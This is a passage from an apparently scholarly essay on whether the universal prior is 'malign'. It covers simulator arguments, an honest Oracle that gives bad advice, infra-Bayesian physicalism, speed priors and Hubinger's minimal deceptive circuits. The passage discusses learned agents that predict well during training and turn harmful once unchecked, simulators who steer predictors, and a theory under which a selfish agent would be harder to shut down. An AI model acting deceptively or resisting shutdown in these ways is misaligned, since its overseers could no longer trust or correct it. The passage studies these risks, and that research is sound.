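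The exchange ended with neither persuaded. Christiano considered the comparison of bits a "blow-out" in the simulators' favour, but was less sure that civilisations would want to do any of this. Cohen still thought the search program was probably simpler.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the case while arguing that AI systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They compare three explanations of a dataset of human actions: a model of Earth with a pointer to the data, a direct sample from important and exploitable worlds, and intelligent beings who broadcast such a sample. They argue that the direct sample is simpler than the broadcast, because intelligence alone doesn't lead beings to broadcast. The beings must also accept that the scheme takes a lot of resources and that they can never check whether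 it worked.

Cohen and Hutter also call part of Christiano's original reasoning a mistake. He had said that the bits needed to locate the camera leave room for other explanations to do better. They answer that the simulators need the same bits to pick a location to imitate, and add that they have struggled to get clarity from him on this point. In 2021 Christiano answered that the simulators need only the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, which is about 30 bits for a billion predictions.

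That answer is reasonable against the plain direct hypothesis, which has to define a camera in the language of physics, while the simulators can recognise one. But it doesn't work against the program that searches for important data, which saves the same number of bits. The outcome depends on whether such a search takes fewer bits to write than a world whose inhabitants would carry it out, and neither side has written either program.

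### Simulators who share our physics

Another version of the argument avoids the puzzle about output rules. It began as a comment by the computer engineer Wei Dai on Cole Wyeth's essay *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. Wyeth studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using the universal prior. He had treated being in a simulation as a hypothesis that only incurs a complexity penalty, since it seems to add simulators to a physics that already explains the data.

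Dai imagined two universes with the same laws and different starting conditions. One contains Predictoria, where people use the universal prior. The other contains Adversaria, a civilisation that has colonised its universe and built a trillion full-scale physical copies of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. Writing $K$ for the length of the shortest description, the programs for the real planet and for one copy have lengths of about

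$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{Predictoria's start}\mid\text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{Adversaria's start}\mid\text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer to one copy})$$

The nanobots and the simulation technology add nothing to the second sum, because they develop from the starting conditions as the program runs. If the starting conditions and the pointers take about the same number of bits to specify in both cases, each copy gets about as much weight as the real Predictoria, and a trillion copies together have an advantage of 40 bits. Adversaria doesn't need to guess an output rule, because the program reads a camera in the copy just as the direct program reads the real one.

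Dai noted that the argument also requires civilisations at Predictoria's stage to be fairly likely to turn into Adversarias. If one in 1,000 does, the advantage shrinks by 10 bits. The factor of a trillion is less certain. It assumes that most of the copies are as easy to point to as the original, but the weights of all possible pointers can't sum to more than one. If a short description picks out the earliest copy, that copy may already hold most of the weight, and building more would add little.

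Conversations with other researchers later led Wyeth to take the argument more seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to Predictoria's planet. The Adversaria hypothesis has to point to that planet too, but most of the pointer needs no extra bits because Adversaria simulates only places with decision makers. The direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot or a brain, since its data could otherwise come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Wyeth can't tell whether this takes more bits than Adversaria's laws, but he argues that it can't take many more, because intelligence takes few bits to specify under laws that fill a universe with intelligent life.

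He then lists what the argument requires. Adversaria must:

- be simple to compute;
- evolve intelligent life, because a program that specified intelligence outright could use it to point to Predictoria's decision makers directly;
- do so fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits;
- contain life that cares a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible worlds;
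- have a large amount of usable computing power;
- perhaps coordinate with other would-be simulators, who may be unable to reason about one another.

Predictoria, for its part, must be computable and preferably simple, and its people must be able to reason about Adversaria.

The conditions on Adversaria matter only as far as they make suitable worlds rare. If one simple world in ten met each of the six conditions, independently of the others, the six together would add about 20 bits. That would offset half to two thirds of the 30 to 40 bits that Xu credits to importance weighting. The conditions on Predictoria don't make any program longer, but the plan fails if the people using the prior don't meet them. The timing condition may be easier to meet than it looks, since a program can specify a late date briefly if the date is a round number. Wyeth suspects, though, that simple fixes of this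 kind end up specifying intelligence directly.

Wyeth concludes that even if every condition holds, Adversaria doesn't drastically outweigh the alternatives at the start, and it loses probability over time. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### How many false predictions the true explanation allows

The loss of probability over time follows from the earlier bound on total log loss. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $\mu(x)$ the probability it gives to the data $x$. The predictor's probability $M(x)$ is a sum that includes $w\,\mu(x)$ and has no negative terms, so

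$$M(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$$

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) - \log_2 w$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive digits, so $-\log_2 M(x)$ is the predictor's total log loss and $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ is that of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg proves that, for every sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. The same bound holds from any later moment onwards, if $w$ is the true hypothesis's weight at that moment.

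The bound on future excess loss therefore depends on the two sums of bits. If the simulators' programs outweigh the true explanation by 20 bits after all the data so far, the true explanation holds about a millionth of the weight, and the simulators' false predictions can add at most about 20 bits of excess loss in total. Suppose that the simulators' programs and the true explanation are the only hypotheses left, that the true explanation always predicts the next digit with certainty, and that a million observations follow. The simulators can distribute this loss across the observations in different ways.

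| When the simulators' programs deviate | Excess loss | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All at observation 1,000 | 20 bits at once | One false answer, given with near certainty |
| All at observation 1,000,000 | 20 bits at once | One false answer, given with near certainty |
| Half of all remaining weight at each of 20 decisions | 1 bit each time | Twenty false answers, each given a probability of 50% |
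| Never | 0 bits | None |

If the simulated agents want 90% confidence in each false answer, each one adds 3.3 bits of loss, and they can give six. In the second case, someone who checked the first 999,999 predictions would find no excess loss. Over the full million, the average excess is 0.00002 bits per observation.

Defenders of the universal prior can conclude from this that the simulators can do only a finite amount of manipulation. When reality contradicts a prediction, the programs that made it lose their weight, and that weight shifts to the true explanation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) similarly shows that, for sequences without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and that changing the universal machine alters that number only by a constant. If the true explanation already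 outweighs the simulators' programs by 100 to 1, the simulators can't move any single prediction by more than about one percentage point.

The bound also limits Dai's argument. Dai suggested that Adversaria could shut down each copy after interfering and start a fresh one from an untouched Predictoria, so that the simulations would never lose weight relative to the real planet. But every program's weight is fixed before the first observation, including the weight of programs that point to copies built later, so replacing copies can't add to the total. A predictor that gave interference a constant probability of 1% a day would lose 0.0145 bits each day that none came, and would use up an allowance of 20 bits in less than four years. The probability a predictor gives to interference therefore has to fall towards zero.

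Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting. A full description of a simulated Predictoria has to specify the moment of interference, and only moments with short descriptions carry much weight. At most 2,047 moments can be described in ten binary digits or fewer, which is about 0.2% of the first million moments and 0.0002% of the first billion. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth adds that this could take many years and that important moments would remain the most suspect.

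People who think the prior is malign can answer that one false prediction may be enough. In the comments under Wyeth's essay, one participant argued that the bound keeps even a computable version of Solomonoff induction well behaved. Another replied that agents with their own goals also predict very well on average, stay far below the bound, and can wait as long as they like before making an error that serves them. The second commenter offered about $400 for an explanation of how bounds on prediction error could rule out such agents. The bound derived above can't rule them out, because it doesn't depend on the order of the losses.

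The same commenter noted that the bound doesn't cover predictions about plans that are never carried out. A team may ask a model to predict the results of ten plans and then carry out only one. The other nine predictions are never tested against observations, so errors in them don't reduce the weight of the programs that made them. Simulators could predict disaster for every plan except the one they favour and predict that one accurately. The team would then choose it without seeing a prediction fail.

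## Whether believing in the simulators would be an error

Wyeth at first rejected the description used so far, of the simulators as attackers who damage predictions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he recalls thinking that the universal prior weighs evidence properly, so its probabilities should be accurate. On this view, if the prior gives a high probability to a simulation whose owners are about to interfere, its users are probably in that simulation and should take the predicted interference seriously.

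This view has some merit, since a team that gets an unwelcome forecast from a good predictor should usually change its plans and keep the predictor. But it assumes that the prior weighs hypotheses properly and that whatever is probable from the predictor's position is also probable from the team's. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### An honest Oracle that gives bad advice

David Matolcsi's 2024 essay *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* sets program lengths aside and considers an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. In its example, humanity is in a territorial dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle how likely its President is to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

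By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be glad. But the Oracle also considers that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would need little computing power. A civilisation could run millions of these simulations for every real decision of this kind, so the Oracle is probably in one. It infers that the simulators want to influence real Oracles that reason the same way. It then estimates what civilisations tend to value and finds that the aliens' values are more common than humanity's. It therefore expects to observe the President approving if humanity gives in and disapproving if humanity fights, and it answers accordingly.

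The argument has four premises:

- The Oracle reports what it expects to observe, whether or not it is in a simulation.
- Simulated Oracles with the same evidence far outnumber real ones.
- The Oracle can learn something about what the simulators want.
- People base important decisions on its answers.

The argument needs the universal prior only if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many Oracles of both kinds, real and simulated, so neither kind outnumbers the other, and the Oracle needs some way to weight them. The universal prior gives a moment more weight when a shorter program can specify its universe and its place there. Simulators who want influence can then run a single simulation in a place that is simple to describe, instead of running millions. Matolcsi finds it strange to weight moments this way. He regards the disputes over output rules and uncomputability as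 distractions, because the argument can rely instead on simulators who live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

Some commenters thought the Oracle had made an elementary mistake. Matolcsi replied that most beings with its evidence really are in simulations, so it is right about what it will probably see. Another commenter called the Oracle defective because it predicts well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one. Matolcsi and this commenter are both right, because the Oracle was built to predict what it will see, but its users needed to know what would happen in the real world.

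Matolcsi explains the mismatch through a poor farmer whose planet the aliens are taking over. The farmer asks why anyone would simulate a destitute farmer's life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard. The farmer's own life is evidence that the Oracle lacks, so he has no reason to share its conclusion.

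Matolcsi's more important reason is that the humans asked for a probability even though the stakes differ between the real world and the simulations. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for each real one. In reality, the President would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving in with 20%. In the simulations, the President always approves of giving in and never of war. The Oracle then gives war a 0.09% chance of approval and giving in a 99.9% chance. But if the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one, weighting each decision by its stakes gives war a score of 900,000 and giving in a score of 201,000. War scores higher whenever the real decision matters more than about 1,430 times as much as a simulated one.

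One commenter objected that expected values also require a prior over worlds, which is what is in doubt. Matolcsi replied that expected values are still harder to exploit, because simulators gain nothing by recreating someone in a tiny simulation if that person gives little weight to tiny simulations. If the simulators offer something of real value in a large simulation, he considers that a fair deal.

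### Whether there is anyone to deceive

Matolcsi's version avoids the part of nostalgebraist's objection that concerns the universal prior itself. There, nostalgebraist argues that the simulators can influence this prior, which is uncomputable, but can't work out which influence they want, and that they could work this out for a fast, practical substitute but can't influence the substitute.

A defender of the malign prior argument replied that theorists routinely study ideal cases and correct for the differences later. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations get even the broad picture wrong. For example, ignoring the thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing leads to errors in the forces calculated for the whole wing. An approximate predictor would contain simulators who study a coarser approximation, which would contain simulators who study a still coarser one, and nobody has shown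 that the errors stay small at every level. The defender pointed to chess programs, which have to consider an opponent who is considering them, and which play quite well even if they treat the moves furthest ahead as random.

Another commenter objected that if a civilisation can see a prediction of its own behaviour and always does the opposite, the only consistent prediction is fifty-fifty, so its message would be random noise. The defender replied that most situations aren't like this. If a civilisation could take $2^{100}$ actions and only two of them are consistent with being predicted, the prediction still conveys 99 bits. Neither had a formal model, and it is still only an assumption that the simulators can aim their influence.

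nostalgebraist had a further objection, and this one applies to Matolcsi's version too. Suppose every civilisation lives in some computable world and is trying to work out which one. The would-be deceivers are then in the same position as their victims. By running deceptive simulations, they use up resources and help to make reality a place where beings like them get deceived. If they all reason alike, each can see that choosing to deceive means that the others will choose the same, so none of them does it. The prior would then be safe to trust.

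A commenter replied that the victims might be badly designed systems that accept the most probable world without considering who benefits. Deceivers with a different design would then have no reason to fear one another. nostalgebraist largely accepted this, but still thought it possible that everyone would trust the prior because nobody bothered to manipulate it. That outcome requires nearly every civilisation to leave the prior alone, and by Xu's reasoning a single civilisation that manipulated it with a short enough program would prevent it.

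### Why the data come from this viewpoint

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, traces the problem to the form of the learner's hypotheses. A Cartesian learner's hypotheses describe its own stream of observations rather than a world in which it is one physical object, so each hypothesis needs laws of physics and a rule for extracting the observations from them. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she describes simulators who write a camera's data into something as simple as electron spins. If this shortens the hypothesis by 100 bits, the learner assigns the simulation $2^{100}$ times the probability it otherwise would.

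Kosoy has also told this as a story. A being of godlike intelligence wakes in a chalk circle with no memories, and seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. Simulators would have a reason to simulate the one being on whom the wizards depend, so their existence would explain why it sees the world from where it does, though not why the world has the laws it has. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and sets out to please the simulators.

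Kosoy says Solomonoff induction isn't essential. The learner needs a preference for simple explanations, a Cartesian viewpoint and enough reasoning power to estimate which civilisations arise in simple universes and what they want. This diagnosis is broader than Christiano's argument, but it depends heavily on that reasoning power. One commenter could not imagine being more than 95% confident of any such cosmic argument. Kosoy replied that this only shows how little anyone knows about the subject, and asked the commenter to imagine that the argument explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. Nobody has such an explanation so far.

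A simpler case, with no simulators, suggests that Cartesian learners do reason badly. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever this happens. A physicist would find that absurd, because the law would have to single out one camera from all the matter in the universe. But the AI's hypothesis already singles out that camera to predict its data, so the exception adds only a few bits of complexity. The AI would therefore be seriously unsure whether a towel can change physics, when it plainly should not be.

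Kosoy also explains why the users need not agree with the learner. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Two Cartesian learners have different priors, because each learner's prior is defined from its own viewpoint. An AI at the centre of a momentous decision could therefore become convinced that it is in a simulation while its users, looking at the same world, have no reason to think so.

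This is close to what changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which a predictor is computing the predictions, so it gives low probability to data coming from a sensor attached to a computer. People would not be surprised by such data, because they know that anything making inferences about the universe has to be part of the universe. The simulators' hypothesis therefore gains probability by explaining something that needed little explanation.

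Wyeth compares this to an argument for God. The argument is that you were unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, and you should find out what He wants. Wyeth used to believe Solomonoff induction would give such an argument negligible weight because it is needlessly complicated. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people should.

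The universal prior has a related gap. It covers every computable sequence of data, but a world that contains an exact Solomonoff predictor and reacts to its predictions may not be computable. The true explanation could then be missing from the hypotheses, and the guarantees about prediction error would not apply.

Wyeth has doubts about the conditions that Adversaria would have to meet. He also doesn't know whether the argument applies to approximations of Solomonoff induction, which any robot that people could build would use. He isn't sure that the question matters for alignment at all.

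### Learners that look for themselves in the world

If the Cartesian viewpoint causes the error, one alternative is naturalized induction, in which the learner's hypotheses describe a world that contains the learner. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that such a learner might apply importance weighting itself, which would remove the simulators' head start. But simulators could respond by running copies of this learner on the data they expect the original to see. A learner trying to work out whether it is the original or a copy would have to take these copies into account, and might again conclude that it is in a simulation.

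In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a theory that would block this response. Each hypothesis describes a universe as if from outside, along with the outputs of the programs that the universe might run. If a hypothesis leaves something entirely open, it contains a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the learner plans for the worst of them. The learner knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running.

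A universe counts as running a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose one output would switch on a lamp with 80% probability and the other with 50%. The difference is 30 percentage points, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 30%. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the learner will see a red room, the learner considers its own program with a red room as input. If the physical world would differ depending on whether the program then raised the left or right hand, the hypothesis predicts that the learner will see a red room.

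In this theory, no hypothesis needs a separate rule for reading a camera, so simulators gain nothing by offering a simpler rule. They also gain nothing by running more copies. Kosoy argues that the number of copies has no clear meaning. For instance, if a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it runs two copies of its AI. In the theory, it matters only whether a universe runs the learner on certain observations, not how many times, so Adversaria's trillion copies of Predictoria would count for no more than one.

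The simulators' universe would still be among the hypotheses, and it could still outweigh ours if its laws were much simpler. But Kosoy conjectures that learners of this kind in the same universe would come to agree, because none of them gives its own viewpoint special status. If she is right, such an AI would believe in simulators only when its users should too, and Wyeth's original view would be correct for it. She has not proved the conjecture. She also thinks some Cartesian learners might discover physicalist hypotheses on their own, which would reduce the problem.

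The theory requires that running more programs never make an outcome worse by the agent's standards. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must therefore treat its own death as the worst possible outcome and welcome every extra copy of itself. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can apparently imagine worlds worse than nothing, and they note that it would make a selfish agent harder to shut down. They present the mathematics for finite cases and have not yet proved that such an agent learns efficiently.

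### Refusing to reward the simulators

Another proposal keeps the learner's hypotheses but changes how it acts on them. A commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that simulators would try to influence an agent's beliefs only if doing so changed the agent's behaviour. An agent with a firm policy of ignoring them would give them no reason to try, much as someone who never pays blackmailers gives them little reason to make threats.

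Another participant replied that a decision theory chooses actions using a model of the situation, and this model comes from the suspect prior. An agent with malign hypotheses predicts that most of its available actions will lead to disaster, and it doesn't experience this as an attack. To conclude that its hypotheses are malign, it would need another belief from the same prior.

The first participant answered that the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. On this view, if the agent's policy is to ignore simulations, the probability that anyone is simulating it to gain influence falls to zero, and its model favors the hypothesis that it is in the real world. The other participant did not see what ignoring a simulation would mean for an agent that has to rely on its own model of the world.

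The proposal could reduce the simulators' influence, but expecting it to eliminate that influence is too optimistic, because some civilisations would misjudge the agent's policy or simulate it for other reasons. The agent would also have to know what it values independently of the suspect beliefs. If it is meant to learn its values by observing people, simulators could lead it to believe that those people are imitations with different values, and it would then faithfully adopt the wrong values.

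A pure predictor can't use this defence, because it has no policy about rewards or threats and only reports probabilities. Its users would have to refuse instead, and they couldn't tell from a figure of 99.9% alone how much of it comes from simulators.

### Steiner's case that it hardly matters

Charlie Steiner argued in 2022 that the universal prior is malign but that this isn't a big deal. He had expected it to be benign because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. Rough estimates of program length changed his mind. To explain a computer's data, a program can compute a universe from a few hundred bits of physics and describe the computer's design in a few thousand more. But it also has to pick out that computer from all the similar ones across the branches of a quantum universe, which probably takes far more bits than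 the physics or the design. The simulators only have to pick it out from the computers that use the universal prior.

Steiner's conclusion therefore depends on how many computers consult an exact Solomonoff predictor. If only one in the universe ever does, the simulators can specify it in very few bits, and he is confident that they would control the answer. If every similar computer does, the simulators need as many bits to pick out a particular user as the direct explanation does, and the answer is probably safe. The exception is a user who stands out, such as the first ever to find such a predictor and stake a crucial decision on it.

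Steiner calls the result mostly a curiosity because nobody has an exact Solomonoff predictor. A practical system could not run the simulators' world, so it would have to guess what they want by abstract reasoning, which he thinks would be very hard even in principle. Simple universes can have complicated inhabitants, as ours does, and it is rarely clear how a string of bits would serve anyone's long-term goals. He allows for special cases, such as someone rigging a bomb to destroy the universe if the predictor's next bit is 1. We could then perhaps expect most simulators to choose 0.

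Matolcsi expects superintelligent systems to learn at least a little about what simulators want, and argues that a little would be enough. Suppose that in the Oracle example only 51% of the simulations reward giving in and 49% reward war. With 1,000 simulations for each real case, the Oracle would give a 51% chance of approval for giving in and 49% for war, so it would still favour giving in. One commenter doubted that it could learn even that much, because simulators with almost any values would want more computing power, so the existence of a simulation is little evidence of its owners' values. Matolcsi answered that all simulators would gain if people handed power to an AI that worked out what simulators value and then served those values. He still agrees with Steiner that the argument probably has no practical importance in the near future, and thinks there are more ordinary reasons why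 a truthful Oracle would be hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

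## Whether trained predictors with limited computation inherit the problem

Any predictor we can build is computable, so at best it approximates Solomonoff induction, usually by limiting how long each program can run. Sterkenburg argues that calling a system an approximation in this sense is almost uninformative. For any computable prediction method, someone could define a universal machine on which only that method finishes within the time limit, so the method would count as an approximation. The predictions of two approximations may also never converge.

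Whether a language model shares the universal prior's faults or virtues therefore depends on which programs it can represent and which of those its training favours, not just on how closely it resembles the prior.

### Running a civilisation and reasoning about one

In Christiano's original argument, a program simulates a whole world until its inhabitants start sending data. No trained model could simulate a whole world, but a capable one might reason about what simulators would probably want, as people already do. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a compact, efficient hypothesis that reasons this way about the probability that Earth is in a "zoo", a replica whose alien keepers may interfere.

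A commenter on that essay doubted that this would work, because the program would seemingly have to simulate the keepers to predict what they would show. The commenter also couldn't see why an Earth under alien control would get more weight than an Earth that nobody controls. Matolcsi's 51% example partly answers the first doubt, since slight information about what simulators want can be enough to change a prediction.

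The second doubt is harder to answer here than in the original argument. Simulators who evolve inside a computed world add no code to the program, so nobody can delete the malign part and keep a shorter, benign predictor. But a program that reasons abstractly about simulators may consist of an ordinary predictor of Earth's data plus extra reasoning that occasionally overrides it. Without the extra reasoning, the program would be shorter, faster and just as accurate on all the data so far. The malign version can compete only if the extra reasoning adds nothing to the program's length or running time, for instance because the best available predictor is already a general reasoner that can think about simulators whenever the question seems relevant.

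### Short programs and fast programs

The universal prior ignores running time. A speed prior, an idea associated with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, penalises it. In a simple version, a program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps gets a weight of

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. This is a mild penalty. A program that takes $10^{100}$ steps loses only about 332 bits, and the direct explanation, which computes our universe from its laws to reach one camera, also takes an enormous number of steps. The penalty therefore does little to favour the true explanation over the simulators. It mainly favours shortcuts that predict the camera without computing a world at all.

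A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* prefers a strict time limit. This method, cut-off induction, gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length that finishes within a fixed time, but it still favours simplicity. Suppose the programs are 1,000 bits long and a good predictor needs only 300. The other 700 bits can take any values without affecting the output, so $2^{700}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs compute this predictor, and together they hold $2^{-300}$ of the weight. By the usual argument, the total log loss of cut-off induction exceeds that predictor's by at most 300 bits.

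This bound has the gap described earlier, because it doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Another participant also objected that simulating our universe takes so much computation that the time limit would usually exclude it from the hypotheses. The learner would then have to search for any efficient program that works, and it might find another, better induction method with its own prior. The proponent replied that most science outside particle physics also consists of efficient approximations. He added that an induction method that runs some predictor is almost never the shortest way to write that predictor.

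He is right if the induction method has to contain the predictor, but it could learn the predictor from the data instead. Suppose an accurate predictor takes 10,000 bits to write, while a general learning method takes 2,000 bits and loses 3,000 bits more than the accurate predictor while learning. The learning method's total is 5,000 bits lower, so after the data is seen, it has $2^{5000}$ times as much weight. A learning method need not have goals. But once one has most of the weight, the predictions depend on how that method weights hypotheses, which the limits on length and time don't control.

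### The smallest circuit for a task

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether a much stricter penalty on computation would keep agents out. Specifically, he asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because doing so serves its own goals. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each step of its computation needs its own gates, so it can't save space by repeating one instruction $10^{100}$ times.

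Christiano suspected that trained predictors with limited computation don't inherit the problem. If the agent goes through complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and have the decision to predict well built in, with no way to reverse it. Like the argument for deleting the extra reasoning about simulators, this doesn't cover agents that the task itself requires. A small circuit that predicts a hostile player's moves may still need a model of that player.

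The intuition is difficult to prove. The natural approach is to give a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But the daemon's computation could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove, so a proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the answer is probably yes, because a small, fast program may work by finding and running another program.

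1. Take a varied family of tasks, such as classifying an image on the basis of some labelled examples. Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score across the family first searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and then runs it.
2. Assume that for at least one task in the family, this search finds a deceptive policy, which performs well in training and later causes harm.
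3. Combine the family into a single task that starts by picking one of the original tasks at random.
4. The score on the combined task is the average score across the family, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. When the dangerous task comes up, the circuit finds the deceptive policy and runs it.

The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. If simple explanations mostly do best on real data, a fast search will have to select policies at least partly for simplicity. Any danger in a simplicity prior will then also be present inside the circuit that runs the search, even if people chose that circuit for its small size.

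One commenter noted that the proof uses no facts about deception, so it would work for any other property of a circuit, and that it doesn't need the assumption about search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks has the property on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. The case for danger therefore rests on the two assumptions, and Hubinger agreed that the role of search was to make them plausible.

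Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search at all. People use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier by hand, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anyone could find, so it could have the finished policies built in. Hubinger answered that building in policies takes more gates with each added task. If each task's policy needs 1,000 gates and one learning procedure for all the tasks needs a million, then learning takes fewer gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat a search.

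The construction removes the guarantee that penalising computation yields safe programs, but it doesn't show that any particular fast program is dangerous. Someone who doubts that simple programs are deceptive has no reason to accept its second assumption. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learners strongly favour simplicity. One reason is weight sharing, in which a neural network uses the same parameters in many places. Without it, each step of a network's computation needs its own correctly set parameters, much as each step of a circuit needs its own gates. Christiano thinks such networks are probably benign. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* notes that a large enough convolutional network, which applies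 one small set of parameters across a whole image, can run the Game of Life. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also share parameters across every position in a text.

### Agents that reason from a better prior

Christiano has also argued that neural networks have a version of the problem that doesn't depend on other universes. Fitting a network to data implicitly uses a prior that doesn't match what people believe on reflection. This mismatch stops mattering with enough data, but when data is limited, the network may do best by learning about the world indirectly, through a component that reasons from a better prior.

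An intelligent agent could work out such a prior before seeing much data. For example, it could ignore hypotheses that don't explain why it exists, or under which its choices make no difference. If specifying this agent takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the agent gets more weight than a direct model of the world. The same calculation favoured the 2,000-bit learning method. The added claim here is that the simplest good learners will be agents trying to predict well. Christiano expects this to happen if, for instance, people train a system with a broad prior to answer informal questions. The result would most likely be an agent that reasons about how people use language.

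He worries that training could find an agent that wants something unrelated to accuracy, and that this agent could stop predicting well once nobody can check its answers. An agent with almost any goal can have a reason to predict well during training, and a simple goal takes fewer bits to specify than a complicated one. His second concern is that the wrong prior could hurt some agents more than others. An agent that wants to help people has to answer hard questions about what they would want, and bad generalisation on those questions would put it at a disadvantage to an agent with a simple goal, which may never need to answer them.

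Christiano sees both concerns as huge obstacles in theory but considers it unclear how serious either is in practice, and he would rather give the system a better prior from the start. The weakest step in the argument is from learning to agency. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes transformers trained on tasks at several levels of complexity. Given new examples in a prompt, they consistently used the simplest type of hypothesis that was sufficient, even though a more flexible type would also have fitted. These networks had learned a prior and applied it to new data, as Christiano predicts. But the experiment concerned simple differences, such as the number of dimensions in a problem, and a network can select between such hypotheses without having goals.

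### What simplicity means to a neural network

The arguments so far assume that trained networks favour short programs. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025) that seems to support this. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function the network computed. Each function mapped strings of zeros and ones to a yes or no. The probability of a function $f$ roughly followed $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, where $\tilde{K}(f)$ measures the size of a description of $f$ after it is compressed with a common method, Lempel-Ziv.

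Sterkenburg warns against reading the formula as the universal prior, despite the resemblance. Every predictor favours data that some compressor shrinks well, so a match with one compressor identifies one particular bias. Lempel-Ziv compression works by finding repeated strings, so it can't shorten the digits of pi, although a short program prints them. The malign prior argument depends on short programs with complicated output, such as a few laws of physics that eventually produce a civilisation, and a bias towards repetitive functions gives those programs no advantage.

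Results on transformers are also mixed. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews findings that networks learn simpler functions first and more complex ones later in training, and that unusual activation functions (the rules by which a network's units respond to their inputs) can make networks favour complexity instead. It also reports 2026 work on rules that depend on only a few digits of the input, such as whether an odd number of five chosen digits are 1. Transformers favour simplicity so strongly that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn. Such rules take very little code to write, which suggests that the simplicity transformers favour is not short program length.

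The closest link to the universal prior is a theorem. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same block of parameters repeatedly until they halt. Training usually includes weight decay, a pressure towards small parameters. Musat proves that for a function $f$ whose shortest program is $K(f)$ bits long, the smallest parameters that compute it satisfy

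$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\delta$ is the smallest size a non-zero parameter can have, and $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the parameters' sizes, each raised to the power $p$. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the right-hand side is about 50,000. The left-hand side doesn't depend on how many times the network repeats its block, so, like the universal prior, it doesn't penalize long running times.

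Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest parameters to the size of the smallest circuit, for a type of network without this kind of loop. A network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers is therefore closer to Christiano's circuits, while a looped network is closer to Solomonoff's programs. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also works in a loop, and Musat notes that this lets it, in principle, run any program. The argument about small circuits is therefore less reassuring for models that reason at length.

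But the theorem applies only to the best possible solution, which training may never reach. Musat also thinks it unlikely that all the networks that fit the data, weighted by a standard prior over parameters, would together resemble the universal prior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence both for and against a built-in simplicity bias, and proposes adding one to the training objective. If developers adopted such objectives, the malign prior argument would apply more directly to their models than to current ones.

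### What a model takes its camera to be

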